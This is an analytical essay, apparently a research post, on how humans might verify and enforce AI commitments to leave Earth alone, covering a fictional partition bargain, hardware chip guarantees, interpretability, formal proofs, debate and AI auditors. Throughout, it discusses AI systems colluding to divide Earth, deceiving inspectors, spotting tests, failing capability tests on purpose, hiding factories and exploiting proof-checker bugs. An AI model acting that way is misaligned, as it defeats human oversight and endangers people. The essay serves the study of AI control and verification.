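### A fictional bargain over Earth

A 2026 work of fiction describes how rival AI systems might build a joint enforcer. Two systems with goals hostile to human control have gathered conventional and biological weapons. A third works for the United States. The first two care little for Earth and offer to let the third do as it sees fit there if all three divide the rest of the universe. One of the two gets 50%, the other 25%, and the third holds 25% for the United States and its allies. The two hostile systems get more than they could expect from a war because the third wants to avoid the deaths and would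 rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

The three design a new AI to enforce the bargain, along with a public treaty on AI arms control. Most governments know only about the treaty. The enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories spend nearly a year making new chips that can run nothing else.

In the meantime, the parties rely on cruder measures. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new system. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. The deal could collapse at any time in these months, and the two hostile systems stay ready to attack. Even once the enforcer is running, the AI systems in the story are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built the division of space into its goals.

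The author chose to write a version of the story in which the bargain holds, partly because that was easier to work out than a collapse. The story is still useful for seeing what the enforcer adds. Earth escapes the two hostile systems because they don't much want it and the third system cares about people. The enforcer only makes that bargain last. If all three had wanted Earth, the enforcer could have policed an agreed partition just as well. Humans also get less than a reserve would give them, since Earth passes to an AI system that serves one country and its allies.

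### Chips that run only one program

The chips in the story resemble those proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that monitors how the chip is used. The second processor could also enforce rules. An extremely strict rule would allow the chip to run only one approved program.

Rivals would worry about hidden weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that two hostile blocs could each make a monitoring processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure,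 so each could build its own, with one inside the other. Duplicating the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

According to Aarne and Petrie, countries outside both blocs could trust such a device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. If the two blocs were rival AI systems, humans would be the outsiders, and an agreed partition would itself be the result of collusion between the systems.

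Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat slips in n altered devices, the chance that at least one goes for testing is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of catching at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, about 10% if there are 100, and 0.1% if there is only one. Random tests are good at catching large numbers of secretly altered chips, but one altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the controlled system. A party could also avoid the new chips by hoarding old ones or making unrestricted ones in secret, so the enforcer's owners would have to track both.

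*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, estimates that chips that reveal tampering but don't prevent it are one to five years away. For chips that prevent tampering, it lists the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure as the main difficulties.

The rules on such a chip need not be permanent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours designs whose functions can change as AI and its governance change. That makes sense because AI changes quickly, but anyone who can approve an update could also remove the protection for Earth.

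### How much trust would an enforcer need?

States could also build an AI system to enforce the agreement. If it controlled their weapons, it could detect and punish a breach, and it could examine each side's secrets without passing them on. Rival states could train it together and share custody of its weights. Some advocates expect governments to accept this because they will already rely on AI for their armies and economies, and because the alternative may be a war or a rival's complete dominance within months.

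The enforcer itself could be a trap. One side might sabotage it during training, and every tool for checking it would need checking in turn. Advocates reply that it only has to be better than the alternative. Suppose that two equal rivals contest resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20, leaving each with 40 on average. An enforcer that costs 4 would leave each with 48. If there is a probability f that a hidden flaw leaves one party with nothing, that party still prefers the enforcer to war when

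48(1 − f) ≥ 40,

so it can tolerate a risk of up to about 17%. If war would destroy only 5, each could expect 47.5 from fighting, and the tolerable risk falls to about 1%. The more destructive the war, the less the parties need to know about the enforcer before accepting it.

That is worrying for anyone outside the deal. If the rivals are AI systems, a flaw in the clause that protects Earth does not hurt them, so they have little reason to look for it unless one of them cares about humans. If states build the enforcer, at least some humans take part. But leaders with loyal AI systems could use the settlement to take everything from other countries or from their own citizens, and the enforcer would then protect what they had taken.

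Critics also doubt that there would be time to build it. As the stakes rise, a party that fears losing may attack before negotiations finish, so AI would have to make agreement easier before it made a sudden victory possible. Smaller agreements could come first, each making the next one easier, but a side that was about to win would have little reason to keep making them.

### Would the enforcer be a new sovereign?

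Leskelä largely sets aside enforcers that punish, because a world with one would no longer have several powers keeping one another in check. A reader asked whether even an arbitrator that only verified promises would be a singleton, a single power that nobody can overrule. The arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than the parties, so it might be able to rule them even if its designers didn't intend that.

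A reserve under a joint enforcer has to be self-enforcing only until the enforcer takes over. Each rival must prefer building the enforcer to fighting, and while the work continues, must prefer finishing it to attacking, even when an attack looks most promising. In the story, that period lasts nearly a year. Simultaneous disarmament in small steps would help, because no party would gain a large advantage over the others.

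After the handover, the parties obey because the enforcer is stronger than they are. Fearon's gunslingers had no such enforcer. Earth's safety then depends on the enforcer's goals and on who can change them.

| Who can change or shut down the enforcer | Can it stop one AI system from breaking the deal? | Does it protect humans if all the AI systems turn against the reserve? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one AI system | No | No |
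| All the AI systems together | Yes | No |
| All the AI systems and humans together | Yes | Yes, while humans can use their veto freely |
| Nobody | Yes | Yes, if its goals are right and stay right |

Rival AI systems would probably prefer the second arrangement. It would protect each of them from the others and let them correct mistakes, but it would also let them agree to replace the reserve with a partition. An enforcer that nobody could change would remove that danger but make any error in its goals permanent, and the systems in the story weren't sure they had avoided one.

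In theory, a human veto would avoid both problems. The AI systems would have to grant it while humans still controlled something the systems needed, such as the chip factories. They would also have to leave humans free to use it, because a system that controlled the people who held the veto would in effect control the veto.

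## Could AI systems verify each other's commitments?

Rivals need to inspect a joint enforcer, a treaty-following delegate or a promise trained into a system's own weights before they can rely on it. Suppose AI system A gives its rival B an exact copy of its weights. B could use the copy to try to predict whether A would still leave Earth alone in ten years, when A might be able to take it without a fight. B could examine the copy's internal workings, run the copy in invented situations where betrayal would benefit A, or study how A's makers trained it.

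| Method | What B could learn | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the mechanism | What parts of the network represent and how they affect its output | How those parts would combine in a situation that nobody has examined |
| Running the copy | What A does in the situations B invents | What A does in situations unlike them |
| Studying the training | What A's makers rewarded and how the weights changed | What else A could have learned from the same rewards |

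### How well can AI systems read code?

Even short programs, which should be the easiest to inspect, have caused problems. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a 2013 contest in which 21 programs played single rounds against one another and could read or run their opponents' code. The top three ignored that code and moved at random, and the winner defected about 80% of the time.

Glass cites this as a sign of how badly code analysis failed, but luck also affected the ranking. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter later reran the contest 100 times. By average score, the original winner came third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

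The program with the best average cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated. Against the rest, it waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. The second-place program never cooperated in the original contest, although its author had built it to copy opponents' moves and had expected much more mutual cooperation.

Language models are better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and removed the comments, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.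 Strategies that move at random were harder for models to classify.

A judge that is right 88% of the time about both honest and treacherous programs could still cause many needless conflicts. If 10 in every 100 programs are treacherous, it would accept about one of them and reject about 11 of the 90 honest ones. More than half of its rejections would therefore be mistakes, and in the Earth game each mistake could lead to humans losing the planet.

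Newer models would probably do better. But the strategies came from a public library, whereas a rival could write its program specifically to fool a reader. The researchers also found the right answers by running each program for ten rounds, and B could do the same whenever it knew exactly which situation mattered. B needs to read the code for situations it can't list in advance.

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play two repeated games. Each agent wrote ten programs per run, and after the first, it could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group regularly wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead, and these agents didn't score much better than their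 opponents. But when the researchers modelled successful types spreading through a population, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, so readable code didn't reliably eliminate deception.

After the first round, the programs also analyzed the opponent's code much less while they ran. Instead, the agents adapted to what they had already seen of their opponents. Adapting this way is less useful against a rival that needs to seize Earth only once.

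Inspectors also have to agree on how to interpret what they read. The two extra judges in Glass's dictator game each agreed with the original judge on more than 96% of decisions, and with each other on 93.8%. The five disputed decisions were all borderline, such as whether a strategy that only responds to its opponent counts as practising reciprocity. An Earth reserve's terms are vaguer and would produce similar disputes.

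Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in this game the judge's reading determines the player's move, and there is no separate player who could act differently from what the judge expects. The judge can even settle questions that the documents leave open. For example, when a strategy that shares only with those who would share with it meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text, and the judges chose sharing.

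### Reading a neural network

Neural networks are much harder to read than these programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that one network can't usefully take another's weights as input, because this would require enormous computation and because weights have no fixed meaning, since different sets can produce the same behaviour. Their agents instead write strategies as code, which a language model interprets. This helps an Earth reserve only if the code controls everything the system does near Earth.

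By late 2026, some researchers had become much more hopeful about reading the networks themselves. In 2023, an OpenAI project had rated only about 1.7% of neurons, the simple units in a network, as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

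Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with a single idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

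Larger networks may still take more work to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that one model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 8% or so of the neurons they tested. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each token (a word or piece of a word), so an inspector would have far more activity to follow, even if every neuron had a clear label.

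Inspectors can also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues warn that many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Before trusting its explanation of A, B would need to check that the same method didn't find an equally convincing promise in a random network.

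### Why labelled neurons don't predict what a system will do

A neuron that represents Earth could be part of a plan to protect the planet or a plan to take it. To predict which, B would have to know how that neuron combines with thousands of others in a particular situation.

Suppose a tiny network attacks Earth whenever

2g − 3p > 0,

where g is the gain it expects from attacking and p is 1 when it takes its promise into account. In all of B's tests, g is between 0 and 1, so the total is never above −1 and the network keeps its promise. Years later, a rival's defences fail and g rises to 2. The total is now 1, and the network attacks. B had labelled both quantities correctly, and its test results were accurate.

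B could have found the danger in this example by calculating that the network attacks once g passes 1.5. But in a large network, earlier layers would compute g and p from a huge number of other values. B would have to work out which events could push g that high, or could lead A to decide that the promise no longer applied and set p to zero. A might never have encountered such events in training, in which case B would have no record of how A's neurons responded to them.

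B would also have to deal with the neurons that nobody understands. In a network with a million neurons, 2 to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Most might be unrelated to Earth, but B wouldn't know which ones.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the forum writer testingthewaters, recalls that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour, including in unexpected situations and in models not yet built. B needs this kind of prediction, but a label based on how a neuron responds to familiar text is only indirect evidence of what the whole system would do if it had new weapons and no equal rival.

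Lin and colleagues also note that, mathematically, no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. B might still be able to prove something about a particular system, especially if A had designed it to make the proof possible.

### Running a rival in invented situations

B could skip the explanation and watch what A's copy does. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposed this for two neural networks of roughly human intelligence. The networks couldn't find an intention to kill by inspecting each other's simulated brains, but they could put each other in a scenario where the one being tested could betray its partner.

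An AI inspector, B, could test a copy of another system, A, far more thoroughly than a human interrogator could question a person. It could restart the copy from the same state, change one detail and run the scenario again. If B ran 3,000 independent scenarios without a betrayal, it could be 95% confident that A would betray it in fewer than 0.1% of such situations. Getting that figure below one in a million would take about three million scenarios, which might be feasible for a system with enough computing power.

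But the calculation covers only situations drawn from the same pool. The real opportunity might depend on a technology that neither system has invented, or come after years of experience that the copy lacks. A might also recognise the scenarios as tests, so good behaviour in them wouldn't prove that it would behave well outside them.

Reading could make the simulations more useful. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models' behaviour about as well with individual neurons as with trained methods. B might therefore strengthen the neurons that represent an overwhelming advantage instead of inventing a believable story about how A gained one. The result would be hard to interpret if the change also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

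A would take a risk by allowing any of this. B could use a working copy of A to look for signs of betrayal, but also to find the threats or lies most likely to make A give in. A might agree only if B allowed the same tests on itself, or if both used an inspector that reported only the verdict.

### Studying how a rival learned

Training records could show B what A's makers rewarded. If they had rewarded A for winning negotiations by any means, B would have reason to worry even if A's weights seemed harmless. Leskelä suggests that inspectors could perhaps trace a system's decisions back to its training data, but expects this to be laborious.

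If B had copies of A from before and after a stage of training, it could also look for what had changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models given extra training with the same neuron in the original version. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A record showing that A had been trained to lose interest in Earth would therefore not prove that the interest was gone.

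Even a complete record can fit more than one motive. Suppose one system spares Earth because it values keeping its promise, and another spares it because it expects punishment. As long as punishment is likely, both behave the same way and earn the same rewards. Their behavior differs only once a system can attack without being punished, and their makers may never have trained them on that case.

### Does inspection get easier as systems improve?

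Leskelä leaves open whether it is harder to hide an intention carefully or to detect it. An inspector might fail even if it were more intelligent than the system it inspected. No human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, let alone what it will want an hour later. Systems with different histories would also have different blind spots, which a deceptive system might learn to exploit.

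A reader of the post was more optimistic and thought it at least somewhat likely that one very large network could verify another's commitment by default. Scrutinising an advanced network might be easier than concealing intentions in one, and the inspector might not need to know much about the other network's training. One worry is that a system could modify itself or hand over to a successor after passing inspection. According to a reply, checking the network would be enough in some situations if the system committed in advance to using that network, for example through a blockchain.

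Greater ability would help both the inspector and the system under inspection. The inspector can pause, alter and rerun a copy of the system repeatedly, and the system has to pass every test with one fixed set of weights. But a deceptive system can prepare before the inspection starts, and it needs the inspector to miss only one situation in which it would break its commitment. Rivals of similar ability can probably check each other better than a weak system can check a much stronger one.

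The recent work on neurons gives the optimists some support. Researchers can now explain far more of a network than they could in 2023, although the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and measures. But they mostly studied ordinary models, which had no reason to make themselves hard to interpret. A system that expected its rivals to inspect it might be much harder to interpret.

### Contracts that need less inspection

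If B can't be sure of A's intentions, the two could agree on terms that take effect automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps language models cooperate. In its game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each step uses a chip of the square's colour. Players can promise to use their own chips for some of their partner's later steps, but they don't have to keep the promise.

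Six models played on 80 boards. Without contracts, players failed to honour an average of 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some players may have intended to keep their promises but run out of chips.

In another version, the players could first negotiate a contract that specified in code who would pay for which squares. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

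Contracts in ordinary language worked less well. A judge model reread the negotiation and decided whether it covered each move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 79% under code contracts and 61% with no contract. The players had negotiated help with about as many squares as under code contracts, but they made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. They seemed to rely too heavily on the deal they already had.

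On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player may have missed deals that used its advantage, a mistake that a more capable system might not make. When players could instead negotiate over shares of the final points, one player gave points to the other and received none in return on 39% of these boards.

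Under a code contract, neither player had to judge the other's intentions, because the game enforced the deal. Rival AI systems would have to build their own enforcement system and then inspect it. They would also need terms that code can apply. A CT-Bench contract identifies each square by its row and column, but the parts of a reserve that require legal judgement would be more like the contracts written in ordinary language.

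## Could humans verify the commitments for themselves?

Humans would find it much harder than a rival AI system to learn anything from a copy of A's weights. But checking an answer often takes far less skill than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, yet anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they give 8,633. If A could turn its promise into a claim that is this easy to check, humans could verify it without trusting A or matching its intelligence.

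### How a small program can check a much stronger one

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement must either be an axiom (a starting assumption that everyone accepts) or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that tests each line against those rules and rejects the whole proof if any line fails. Because it only applies the rules, it can be very short. *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro's essay on using proofs to govern AI, cites a 708-line program that checks proofs in the language Metamath, which is short enough for a programmer to read in full.

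Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how little of a long proof a person may need to read to verify it. The theorem says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 11 days, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version in the proof language Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A sceptic can verify this version without reading all those lines, by reading the theorem and the definitions it uses and then running the checker.

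In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The same reasoning applies to a model that is trying to deceive.

But the checker has to work. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. Lean's kernel, the small core that tests each step, was sound. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI system trying to fool humans would look for faults like this one, so humans would want to run important proofs through several checkers written by different people, because a false proof would then have to exploit a fault in every checker.

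### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Formal proofs can cover software as well as mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such a test can show that a program crashes on some input, but it can't show that the program never crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 places where a test feeds data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that

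for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally,

which rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of the checks that programmers write into their code. Claude also patched bugs that it found along the way. The kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked the proofs.

Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. They run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read 180 million lines.

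The guarantee holds for a model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of the Linux operating system, and that runs a program doing one thing at a time. Real hardware could differ from this model, and the libraries could still have other bugs, such as returning a wrong answer without crashing.

Researchers are extending the method to x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86. Like Claude's proofs, this one is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

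### From "cannot crash" to "will never take Earth"

Proving that A will never take Earth would require the same things as proving that a software library can't crash, but each would be far harder to supply.

| What the proof needs | For a software library | For a promise to leave Earth alone |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of failure | A crash, a memory error or a failed check | Taking Earth, including by shading the Sun or controlling governments |
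| A model of the surroundings | One processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Physics, rival AI systems, and people and their institutions |
| A limit on the inputs | One input below 64 MB | Everything A perceives over decades |
| Something to reason about | The library's machine code | Billions of weights and every machine that A controls |

A crash happens inside the computer, and the model describes everything relevant to it. But taking Earth is an effect on the outside world, where the same output from A might be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. A would also exceed the 64 MB limit on inputs quickly, in about a minute if a camera sent it one megabyte a second.

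Humans would have to check the definitions themselves, because a proof checker can't check whether a definition matches what people meant. The cryptography company Succinct ran into this problem when it used Claude to formalise a paper. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. Auditors had to compare every line with the paper, and spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue more generally that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model it.

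A poor definition of "taking Earth" would leave A a loophole even if A proved that it would keep its commitment. Suppose the term meant landing machines on Earth without a government's consent. A could give a valid proof that it would never do this and still bribe a government to consent or put a giant shade in front of the Sun.

Experts can also overestimate what they have verified. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces evidence that other programs ran correctly. Gunton later reviewed the work for the Ethereum Foundation and found that it had established strong security properties for parts of the system, but also listed known limitations and further gaps that had since come to light.

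### Letting an AI system act only with a proof

Omohundro's proposal avoids having to prove anything about a whole neural network. Together with the physicist Max Tegmark, Omohundro suggested provable contracts, which check an AI system's actions one at a time:

1. People write the rules in a formal language such as Lean.
2. The AI system proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rules.
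3. A proof checker on secure hardware, or on a blockchain, tests the proof.
4. The hardware carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

Suppose humans built such a contract into the engine controls of every mining craft, with a rule that no craft may come within ten million kilometres of Earth. To fire the engines, A would have to submit a flight plan and prove from the laws of motion that the craft would stay outside that limit, even allowing for errors in its thrust. Nobody would need to read A's weights, because the check would not depend on A's intentions.

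The contract leaves the hard work to the AI system, which is better at it. Omohundro thinks people should set the rules in advance rather than approve each action, because people would be too slow at approving actions and A could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. Some proofs can also be zero-knowledge, meaning they establish a claim without revealing the information behind it. A could then show that its program obeyed a rule without exposing its code to B, which might make A more willing to be inspected.

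The most serious objection is that people can't write down much of what they want. Keles accepts that people don't need to review proofs, but notes that they do need to review the definitions, the model and the checker, because an error in any of these can invalidate the result. Some things may have no correct definition. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can specify exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, which they can't design well by following a formula.

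Omohundro agrees that formalising safety rules would take enormous effort, and hopes AI systems will translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal language. Formal versions are typically four to ten times as long as the originals, so a 50-page treaty would become 200 to 500 pages. Humans would have to check all of it carefully, because the translator might be one of the systems the treaty was meant to restrain.

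For an Earth reserve, how strong this objection is depends on the rule. Distance from Earth is like the engine, and undue influence over a ministry is like the seat. Sunlight falls somewhere between them. Physicists can calculate how much light one collector blocks, but the limit applies to the total. If the limit is a 0.1% dimming and each collector blocks 0.001%, the first hundred stay within it and the next one breaks the rule. The contract would have to count every collector, including any that A had built secretly.

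A contract, like any limit built into a machine, does not constrain craft that A builds without it. Omohundro acknowledges that the hardware checking the proofs must also be secure.

### Questioning a stronger system

When a proof would be too long to check, humans might still test a claim by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose A tells a colour-blind person that two balls have different colours. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks A whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, A could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

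In 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that a verifier with limited time can, by asking questions, check any claim that a computer could settle with limited memory, even if settling it would take the computer an astronomical number of steps. ("Limited" here means that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The claim must still be mathematically exact, so someone would still have to define what taking Earth means.

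In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each points out the other's errors. In the simplest case, A and B run the same million-step calculation and report different results. The judge asks both for their halfway figures. If these agree, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Each further question halves the range, so after about 20 questions only one step is left, which the judge can work out alone. If either system is honest, the judge gets the right answer.

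Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can give an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids it in theory, as long as small errors in judging the steps don't change the conclusion.

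Experiments give debate some support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story but could see verified quotations from it. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had information they lacked, but this second comparison gave mixed results on other tasks.

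These researchers knew the right answers and told the debaters to disagree. In a debate about whether A will take Earth in ten years, nobody could look up the answer, and B might not want to expose A. If both would rather divide the planet between them, B benefits from letting A win the debate.

### Checking chips and searching for hidden factories

Even a perfect proof about a program is useless if A is running a different one. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement, usually from a chip, of which program the hardware is running. An inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short number that would change if anyone altered the code, and signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The random number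 stops A from replaying an old answer.

As long as nobody can forge the signature, humans learn that this chip was running this program at that moment. But the signature gives them no information about chips they don't know exist, so to rely on A's promise they would also have to establish that A has no hidden computers, factories or weapons.

Arms-control negotiators have struggled with the same problem. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed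 later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs in advance. Data centres and their power supplies are fairly easy to see, and chips could attest to how their owners had used them without revealing the details. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit a site when they didn't match. Giving inspectors more access would reduce doubt but reveal more secrets. Better AI analysis would make both cheating and legitimate secrets easier to spot, so it could make the parties less willing to allow inspections.

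Information that humans learned about an AI system might be dangerous to it mainly because they could pass that information on to its rivals.

Searching also works much better on Earth than in space. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that A has hidden a factory at one of 1,000 possible sites. If they search 900 and find nothing, the chance that a factory exists falls to about 1.1%. If the factory could instead be on any of a million asteroids, searching 900 of them and finding nothing would leave the estimate at almost 10%.

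The inspectors must also be quick. If they have a 20% chance each year of finding a factory, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years. But if A needs only two years to build a decisive weapon there, their chance of finding the factory in time is 36%.

If humans could confirm that A is unable to attack, its intentions would matter less. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make an attack very difficult or impossible. Dismantling a launch site in front of inspectors is one example. Tests of ability are less useful because a capable system can fail on purpose, so a failed launch doesn't show that A can't reach orbit. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) takes as a basic assumption that an AI system can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A successful launch would therefore still show that A can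 reach orbit.

### Relying on an AI auditor

Humans would need AI help with most of this work, from reading hundreds of pages of definitions to searching satellite images. They would then have to trust another AI system as the auditor.

Humans could reduce the problem by asking the auditor for evidence that they can check. Keles observes that a bug report is easy to verify, because anyone can look at the bug. Similarly, if an auditor reports a factory on a particular asteroid, humans can point a telescope at it. But they have no comparable way to check a report that the auditor found nothing, so a dishonest auditor could hide a factory simply by not reporting it.

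Using several auditors helps if they fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of breaches independently, three auditors together miss only 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all of them want to hide the breach, perhaps because they are versions of the same model with the same hidden aims, or because A has offered each of them a share of Earth. The risk of missing the breach is then about 5.1%, and adding more auditors can't bring it below 5%.

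Bergemann and colleagues study how to get honest reports from AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown. Their framework, which they call preliminary, includes scoring each system partly on what its peers report and linking rewards so that the systems compete. A large reward for exposing the others would give an auditor a reason to do so. For an Earth reserve, the auditor would have to value the reward more than a share of the planet and believe that humans would deliver it.

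An AI system might not believe what humans tell it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AI systems are very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because humans have so much control over them. A company could show a model a forged contract or erase its memory of a promise. A system that sees only short messages in a laboratory would find it especially hard to tell a real offer from a test. One that can browse the internet and talk to many people would be harder to fool.

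Humans have also given AI systems reasons to doubt them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is meant to let models trust a company that makes them an honest offer. Its forum version points out that humans routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. According to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an AI system that doubts it will receive a promised reward needs a better offer. If it thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of receiving the reward, the reward must be four times as large.

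*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests making the promise to a third party who can enforce it by contract, so that the AI system doesn't have to trust the company. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. These remedies might help humans pay an auditor for a single inspection, but they would do much less to secure an Earth reserve, which has to last for decades and which no human court could enforce against A.

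Once AI systems ran the communication networks and satellites, humans couldn't trust what they saw through them. One of those systems could control the screen that reported a proof as valid, or the telescope image that showed an asteroid as empty. To check anything for themselves, humans would need to keep some computers, sensors and communication lines that no AI system had built or could alter.

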